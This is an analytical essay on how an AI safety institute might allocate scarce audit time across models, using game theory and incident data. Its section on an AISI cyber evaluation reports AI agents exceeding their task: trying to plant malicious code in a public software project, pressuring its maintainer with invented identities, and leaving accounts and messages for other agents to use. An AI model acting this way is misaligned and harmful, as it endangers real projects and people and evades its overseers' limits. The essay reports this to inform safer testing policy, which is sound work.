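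Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1, which Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) describes as the first time it had left the British institute out of pre-release testing. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the American government reversed its request in October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is longer than METR's entire window for Mythos 5.1.

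Restrictions can also apply to individual testers. Earlier in the year, according to Stan, the American government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A rule like that could exclude some of an auditor's staff, as security clearances already can.

The Hungarian algorithm can handle such limits if the institute enters a zero wherever a team can't examine a model, but it can't make up for the loss. In the example with two teams, losing access to A cuts the best total from 45 units to 15. The risk of losing access is also a reason to lower the cut-offs and use good auditors while they can still work.

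### An accident at the British institute

An incident during a test can also cause testing to stop. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its cyber evaluations. The evaluation used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. The testers had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access, as was common in such tests.

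Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 actions outside their task in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

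On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The investigation found that no real-world harm resulted, though AISI acknowledges that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. AISI also accepts part of the blame. Some instructions wrongly implied that the agent couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

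Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21 per cent of its runs) and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3 per cent of its runs). The other five models took no such action in 44 runs combined. These rates are rough, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, but they suggest that the danger of testing can vary greatly between models.

The formula for coverage of harm leaves out this danger. In the three-model example, giving A the six-week audit and B the four-week one covers 14 units more than the reverse. Suppose the two extra weeks on A could cause an accident that did 100 units of harm, while extra weeks on B were safe. A 14 per cent chance of that accident would cancel the advantage. We can't tell from AISI's results how likely a harmful accident is. If the runs were independent, 122 without harm would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 2.5 per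 cent per run, and a long audit can include dozens of runs.

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, announced that most evaluation work could resume that week, about nine weeks after the alert. By then the institute had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designs them. Several of its teams had worked on these changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which presumably left them less time for other testing.

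Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.1, during the pause. Its *System Card* (2026) describes them as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. The institute couldn't have run its highest-risk cyber tests on them before release, even if Anthropic had given it access. The three launches of September 22 also fell within the pause. An institute that had saved its best cyber team for the year's most dangerous model might have found the team unable to work when that model arrived.

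Other evaluators may not be able to fill such a gap, because the same problem can affect them. OpenAI reported that two of its external testing partners had found incidents in which model activity went beyond the intended limits of a test. If everyone runs similar tests on the same models, several evaluators may have to stop at once. An institute could prepare a safer version of each important test in advance, for example one with no internet connection. That version would measure less, but testers could keep using it during a pause.

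AISI's cyber testing was running again by early December. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult cyber range AISI had built. AISI will probably need a harder range to tell the next models apart, and the same specialists who carry out the audits will have to spend weeks building it.

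## What if developers and attackers react to the rule?

The sixth condition was that the allocation doesn't change the stakes. It will change them if attackers look for models that auditors have neglected, or if developers alter their models, or what they report about them, to get a shorter audit.

### An attacker who chooses the model

Maximising coverage of harm makes sense if many people misuse many models independently. Suppose instead that one attacker can see how much harm each audit left undetected, and attacks the model with the most. The institute should then make the largest amount of undetected harm in any one model as small as possible, because reducing it in any other model makes no difference.

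At 10 percentage points per auditor-week, audits of 6, 4 and 2 weeks leave 40 units of harm in A, 18 in B and 8 in C, so the attacker chooses A. The institute should move weeks to A until A and B have the same amount left. If A gets a weeks and B gets the rest, this happens when

100 − 10a = 30 − 3(12 − a)

which makes a about 8.2. B gets 3.8 weeks and C gets none.

| Weeks on A, B, C | Left in A, B, C | Most an attacker can do | Coverage of harm |
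|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 60, 18, 6 | 60 | 56 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 40, 18, 8 | 40 | 74 |
| 10, 2, 0 | 0, 24, 10 | 24 | 106 |
| 8.2, 3.8, 0 | 18.5, 18.5, 10 | 18.5 | 93 |

The attacker's reaction is a reason to concentrate more on the most dangerous model than the original audits did. Even if attackers turn to C because they know that nobody has audited it, an attack there can do only 10 units of harm. C would need auditors only if the institute had more than about 15.7 weeks to spend. Equal shares protect C best but leave 60 units of harm in A.

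An institute that has chosen the division with the highest coverage, 10 weeks on A and 2 on B, should move almost two weeks from A to B. On the exponential curve, no such move is needed. The marginal return there is proportional to the undetected harm, so the division of 8.4, 3.6 and 0 weeks both maximises coverage and leaves the attacker as little as possible, 12.2 units.

Sorted pairing also remains optimal if the audit sizes are fixed and every model has the same detection curve. If a higher-stakes model gets a shorter audit than a lower-stakes one, it has both the higher stakes and the larger undetected share. More harm therefore remains in it than would remain in either model if the two audits were swapped.

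The limit of 18.5 units holds whatever the attacker wants, provided there is only one attack. This matters because attackers don't all choose the target with the highest expected damage. Qian, Haskell and Tambe point out in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* that some attackers, including terrorist groups, avoid risk. Such an attacker might prefer a fairly reliable attack through B to one through A that is unlikely to succeed, but the expected harm would still be at most 18.5 units.

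Many attackers use whatever model they have rather than choosing one strategically. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, study a government that faces both strategic and non-strategic attackers. An AI institute facing both would choose between the last two rows of the table based on which kind it expected to do more harm.

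### How protecting one model can endanger another

So far we have assumed that the attacker values harm exactly as the institute does. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) drops this assumption. A defender divides resources among several locations without knowing what the attacker values. The attacker sees the division and picks the location with the highest aᵢpᵢ, where aᵢ is the attacker's gain from a successful attack and pᵢ is the attack's chance of success. The defender's loss can be quite different from the attacker's gain.

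They find that the defender should sometimes leave a location undefended. In an earlier account with the same title, Bier (2005) explains that this is most likely when the budget is tight and the locations differ widely in value. Leaving a location undefended can be right even if an attack on it is certain to succeed.

More surprisingly, the defender may prefer a location to be more vulnerable even when protecting it would cost nothing. Suppose a successful attack using model A would gain a criminal group 20 units and do 100 units of harm to everyone else, while one using model B would gain it 30 and do 30 units of harm. After a 5-week audit of A and a 6-week audit of B, an attack has a 50 per cent chance of success with A and 40 per cent with B. The group expects to gain 10 from A and 12 from B, so it uses B, and the expected harm is 12. Two more weeks auditing B would cut the chance of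 success with B to 20 per cent and the group's expected gain from it to 6. The group would then switch to A, and the expected harm would rise to 50.

Auditors should spend the two weeks on A if they can get access to it. Before making a well-tested model even safer, they should ask which model attackers will target next. They still shouldn't leave known flaws in B.

The result also depends on what else the group could do with its time. If it could gain 11 from another activity, the extra weeks on B would make both models unattractive, so it would attack neither. Bier notes that raising an attacker's costs can therefore work where protecting individual targets doesn't. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, a follow-up, lists the defender's three aims as protecting against attacks, deterring them and deflecting them to less important targets.

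Protection is especially hard to justify when there are many similar targets. If there are N, the defender estimates a 1/N chance that any particular one will be attacked, but the cost of defending each stays about the same. As N grows, the best policy is eventually to leave the similar targets undefended and concentrate on any others that stand out. An institute facing hundreds of small, similar models is in much the same position, unless an automated test can cover them all with little effort.

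But leaving targets out is politically difficult. Bier describes an American formula that guaranteed every state 0.75 per cent of federal grants for terrorism preparedness, regardless of risk. Another programme was meant for the cities at greatest risk, but its list grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. Developers might similarly lobby an audit institute for a share of its time, particularly if an official audit helps them sell their models.

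Bier and her coauthors also find that a central defender does better than separate ones. Separate defenders spend too much when some of their spending only pushes attackers towards somebody else. An AI developer that strengthens its safeguards may send attackers to a competitor. But security spending can also help others, as when protecting one computer stops a virus from spreading, and then separate defenders spend too little. Both effects are likely in AI. Fixing a flaw found only in the developer's own model may deflect the attacker, while fixing a flaw that other models share helps their users if the developer passes on what it learned. A central institute can take both effects into account.

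### Publishing the plan or drawing lots

In Bier's model, the defender should announce how it will divide its defenses among targets. By committing first and publicly, it does at least as well as it would in secret, since it can always choose the same division. It often does better, because an attacker who sees that the most valuable targets are well defended goes elsewhere.

Secrecy can help when resources can't be divided. Bier's example is armed marshals on aircraft. If marshals could be split, it might be best to put the same visible fraction of one on every flight. Since they can't be, and there are too few for all flights, it is better to hide which flights have one.

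The same can apply to an all-or-nothing audit. Suppose the institute can do only one audit, which would remove all the harm from either A or B. If it always audits A, the attacker uses B and causes 30 units of harm. If it secretly audits A with a probability of 77 per cent and B otherwise, the attacker expects to cause about 23 units with either model, about 7 fewer than if the institute always audits A.

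But a secret lottery works only if the attacker can't find out which model was audited. If the attacker tests both models and uses the unaudited one, the expected harm rises to 46 units, and the institute would have done better to audit A every time. Secret lotteries are probably less useful against people attacking AI models than against hijackers, because a hijacker usually gets one attempt, while someone who wants to misuse a chatbot can try several models in an afternoon.

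Publishing the plan has risks too. Attackers who see that A is getting a six-week audit may learn that the institute considers A especially dangerous. Bier also mentions hackers who prefer well-defended systems because breaking into them is more impressive. People who compete to jailbreak new models may feel the same way, so a reputation for careful testing could attract them.

### Developers near a cut-off

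A fixed cut-off gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Suppose a developer earns $1 million for every point that its model scores on a capability test. A score of 50 or more triggers an audit, and the delay costs the developer $5 million. A model that scores 53 then nets $48 million, while one that scores 49 nets $49 million. Any developer that could build a model scoring between 50 and 53 would earn more by releasing one that scores 49.

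If the institute increased the audit gradually, so that each point added only $0.1 million to the cost of delay, developers would have no reason to stop at 49.

How much this matters depends on how the developer lowers the score. Making the model less capable may also lower its stakes, in which case the cut-off has prevented some harm without using any auditors. If the developer only makes the model look less capable, the model gets a smaller audit even though its stakes haven't changed.

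Sorted pairing has no fixed cut-off, because the length of a model's audit depends on how its stakes compare with those of the other models. The ranking is easiest to manipulate when two models have similar stakes, which is also when a swap does the least damage. To get the four-week audit instead of the six-week one, A's developer would have to make its stakes look lower than 30, hiding more than 70 per cent of them. If A's stakes were 32, a small understatement would be enough, but the swap would reduce coverage by only 0.4 units.

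Splitting a product can do more damage. Suppose A's developer splits it into four specialised models with stakes of 25 each. B now ranks highest and gets six weeks, while one of the four new models gets four weeks and another gets two. Total stakes are still 140, but coverage falls from 74 units to 33.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has proposed regulating developers rather than individual models, based for example on a company's total annual spending on AI research or computing power. This would deal with splitting, since the institute could then examine the four models together. But auditors couldn't use a company-wide measure to decide which of the company's models to start with.

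#### Staying under a compute threshold

Developers can stay below a training-compute threshold in several ways. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines some that may be legal, and *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises them. For instance, a developer can use more computing power when the model answers questions, or build on an existing model. Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1 per cent of the compute used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

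Vague accounting rules make it easier for developers to game the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles intended to limit gaming without discouraging developers from reducing risks. The second aim matters because a developer close to the threshold might skip safety training if the extra compute would push its model over.

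A limit on pretraining loss would leave a similar gap. Under the proposal Kaplan examined, each lab would stop pretraining at an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough, but it could still make them more capable through reinforcement learning.

Regulators can reduce the reward for staying below a threshold by keeping the power to regulate models that fall under it. The European Commission may classify such a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this with ESM3, which was trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

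The American cyber benchmark is classified, so a developer can't easily aim for a score just below the threshold. The developer also has less to gain from doing so, because crossing the threshold leads only to voluntary testing.

#### Evidence that developers do this

The evidence is limited, and there seems to be no documented case of an AI developer trimming a model to stay under a legal cut-off. The rules are recent, and the US government has already revoked an earlier one that required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

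A regulator can't tell from a compute figure alone whether a developer was avoiding a rule or saving money. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below California's threshold, for example, but Kaplan credits the company's progress to better algorithms, which any developer would want regardless of the law.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary in Transformer, argues that a company is extremely unlikely to train a frontier model in secret, because it would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government, with a good chance of eventually getting caught. This is a good reason to doubt that companies would conceal a model outright, but it is less reassuring about legal avoidance, which requires no lie.

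Companies in other industries adjust their products to cut-offs. American tax incentives for cars changed at fuel-economy ratings ending in .5, and far more models were rated at or just above those points than just below them. AI developers would have a similar reason to adjust their models if crossing a threshold became expensive.

### Audits that work before they begin

Developers' reactions can also help the institute. If a developer expects auditors to find careless work, it may fix the problems before the audit. The formula for coverage of harm leaves out this effect because it counts only what auditors find.

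Suppose 20 developers each have one model. A developer loses 2 units by taking proper care and 10 if it is caught being careless. It will therefore take care if it thinks carelessness has more than a 20 per cent chance of being caught. For simplicity, assume that auditors always recognise careless work.

| Audits available | Developers who take care if the institute names the models in advance | Developers who take care if it draws lots |
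|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |

With five audits, drawing lots gives every developer a 25 per cent chance of an audit, which is enough to make all of them careful. With two audits, the chance is only 10 per cent, which is too low to make any of them careful, so naming the two models in advance works better.

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) applies similar reasoning about police and speeding drivers to how much schools should reveal about an exam. Incentives need to be concentrated on people who find it hard to do what is wanted. Students who find learning hard should therefore know exactly what the exam will cover, because otherwise they may give up on the whole subject. A vaguer standard is better for more able students, who will then study more widely.

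For AI developers, this suggests that the institute should tell a small company with few safety staff which threats auditors will test, so that the company at least deals with those. A leading developer can prepare for a wide range of threats, so the institute would do better to keep its choice of tests secret. In both cases, the institute should keep the exact questions secret, or developers may train their models to pass the test without making them any safer.

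The institute could also compromise between naming models and drawing at random from all of them. With two audits, it could announce a group of nine models and draw two at random. Each would have a 22 per cent chance of an audit, so nine developers would take care instead of two. This resembles the police crackdowns studied in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005), which shows that occasional periods of intense surveillance can be part of the best policy for police who want to minimise crime.

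Deterrence is the strongest reason not to rule out an audit of C. If C's developer knows that the institute will never audit a low-ranked model, it may spend less on safety, and C's stakes may rise from 10 to 30. Giving C a one in five chance of a one-week audit reduces expected coverage by only about 0.2 units on the exponential curve. A one-week audit would find only 22 per cent of the harm, but it may show whether the developer has made a serious attempt to secure the model. The random audits that help an institute check its ranking can therefore also keep developers of low-ranked models careful.

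Deterrence works only if developers are penalised when caught. If auditors recognised careless work only 60 per cent of the time, the institute would need seven audits instead of five to make all 20 developers careful. If the penalty were 2 units or less, no number of audits would be enough. The Gujarat pollution trial showed that extra visits alone may not deter firms much.

### Checking what developers report

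Institutes often have to rely on developers for the information they use to rank models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes California's law as one that relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, work out which claims to verify. One of their examples is an American benefit for people who report less than $2,000 in assets, where the authority can check only some claims and applicants know how likely a check is. A developer that reports compute just below a legal threshold is in a similar position to those applicants.

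In their model, every check reveals whether a claim is true, and the penalty for a lie is at least as large as the payment the claim would bring. If several outcomes are possible, the authority has to plan for the one that is worst for it. Honest claims for a small payment may not need checking. Among the rest, claims for larger payments generally need more checks because lying is more tempting.

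Their numerical example translates easily to AI. Suppose half of 100 developers have low-risk models. Reporting high risk is worth 1 unit to a developer, and reporting low risk is worth 2 because the rules are lighter. A developer that falsely reports low risk loses 4 units if the institute checks. If the chance of a check is p, lying is worth 2 − 4p on average, which is more than the 1 unit from truthfully reporting high risk whenever p is below a quarter.

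If the institute can make 25 checks or fewer, all 100 developers may claim to be low-risk, and it can't check enough of them to make lying unprofitable. Its best option is to use every check on those claims. If it can make 26, it can credibly threaten to check more than a quarter of the low-risk claims, however many there are. Then only the 50 honest developers make the claim, and checking 13 of them is enough. The institute needs twice the capacity it uses, and developers would lie again if the unused half were cut.

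Das and colleagues also ask whether the authority should wait to see the reports before deciding how often to check each kind. They find that waiting is no better than the best policy fixed in advance when each check has a price and there is no fixed budget. This holds as long as penalties don't rise proportionally faster than the payments people can gain by lying.

Under this model, an institute that ranks AI systems by what developers report and audits only the top ones does the opposite of what it should, because the claims that most need checking are those that put a system near the bottom. But checking a claim is a different job from looking for flaws. An accountant might verify a compute figure in a few days, so the institute could spend a small part of its time checking claims of low risk and still give its longest audits to the systems with the highest stakes.

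#### When only some developers can have an audit

Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, consider a regulator that can audit only k out of n firms. Each firm wants as large an allowance as possible, for example of carbon permits. The regulator's ideal allowance for each firm depends on something only that firm knows. An audit reveals that information perfectly, and the regulator can deny a firm that lied any allowance at all.

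The best policy lets any firm have a basic allowance without an audit. The regulator audits some of the firms that ask for more, chosen at random. An honest firm that is audited gets exactly the right allowance, while a firm that isn't audited gets less than it asked for. The chance of an audit rises with the size of the request, so that no lie is better than any other. For example, if a firm would get twice the basic allowance when it isn't audited, its chance of an audit must be 50 per cent. If it would get four times the basic allowance, the chance must be 75 per cent.

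For AI, the allowance could be how widely a developer may release a model. A developer that accepted a small release would need no audit, while one that wanted to reach everyone would probably be audited. If the institute had no time for that audit, the developer would have to accept a somewhat smaller release. Honest developers would have a reason to welcome audits, since they would do better with one than without. But the regulator would need the power to limit releases, which the American executive order doesn't provide. The audit model also leaves out flaws that auditors miss and developers who don't know how dangerous their own AI models are.

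### Paying auditors for problems that never happen

Auditors respond to incentives too. *Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) simulates 50 auditors and 50 AI companies that gradually copy their most successful peers. A good auditor detects unsafe behaviour 60 per cent of the time but earns 1 unit less than a bad one, which never detects any. Companies can tell good auditors from bad ones but the government can't, and some companies behave safely only when they face a good auditor.

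In the simulation, paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails. When a good auditor appears, companies behave safely, so the auditor bears the extra costs of good methods and earns no bounty. Auditors then stop investing in those methods, and companies go back to being unsafe.

A different scheme works much better. The government pays every auditor 1.2 units per company, but takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. When companies respond to the quality of their auditor, a good auditor now ends up with 0.2 units and a bad one with nothing. Many auditors, though not all, become good, and companies behave more safely. But good auditors can also slow companies down when the risks are too low to justify it.

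These results depend on a simple model in which every company must hire an auditor, while much of today's testing of AI models is voluntary. But they suggest that a government shouldn't judge an institute by how many flaws it finds, because a successful institute may find fewer each year as developers become more careful. An institute that has stopped looking properly would also find fewer, so the government needs its own records of AI incidents to learn what the auditors missed.
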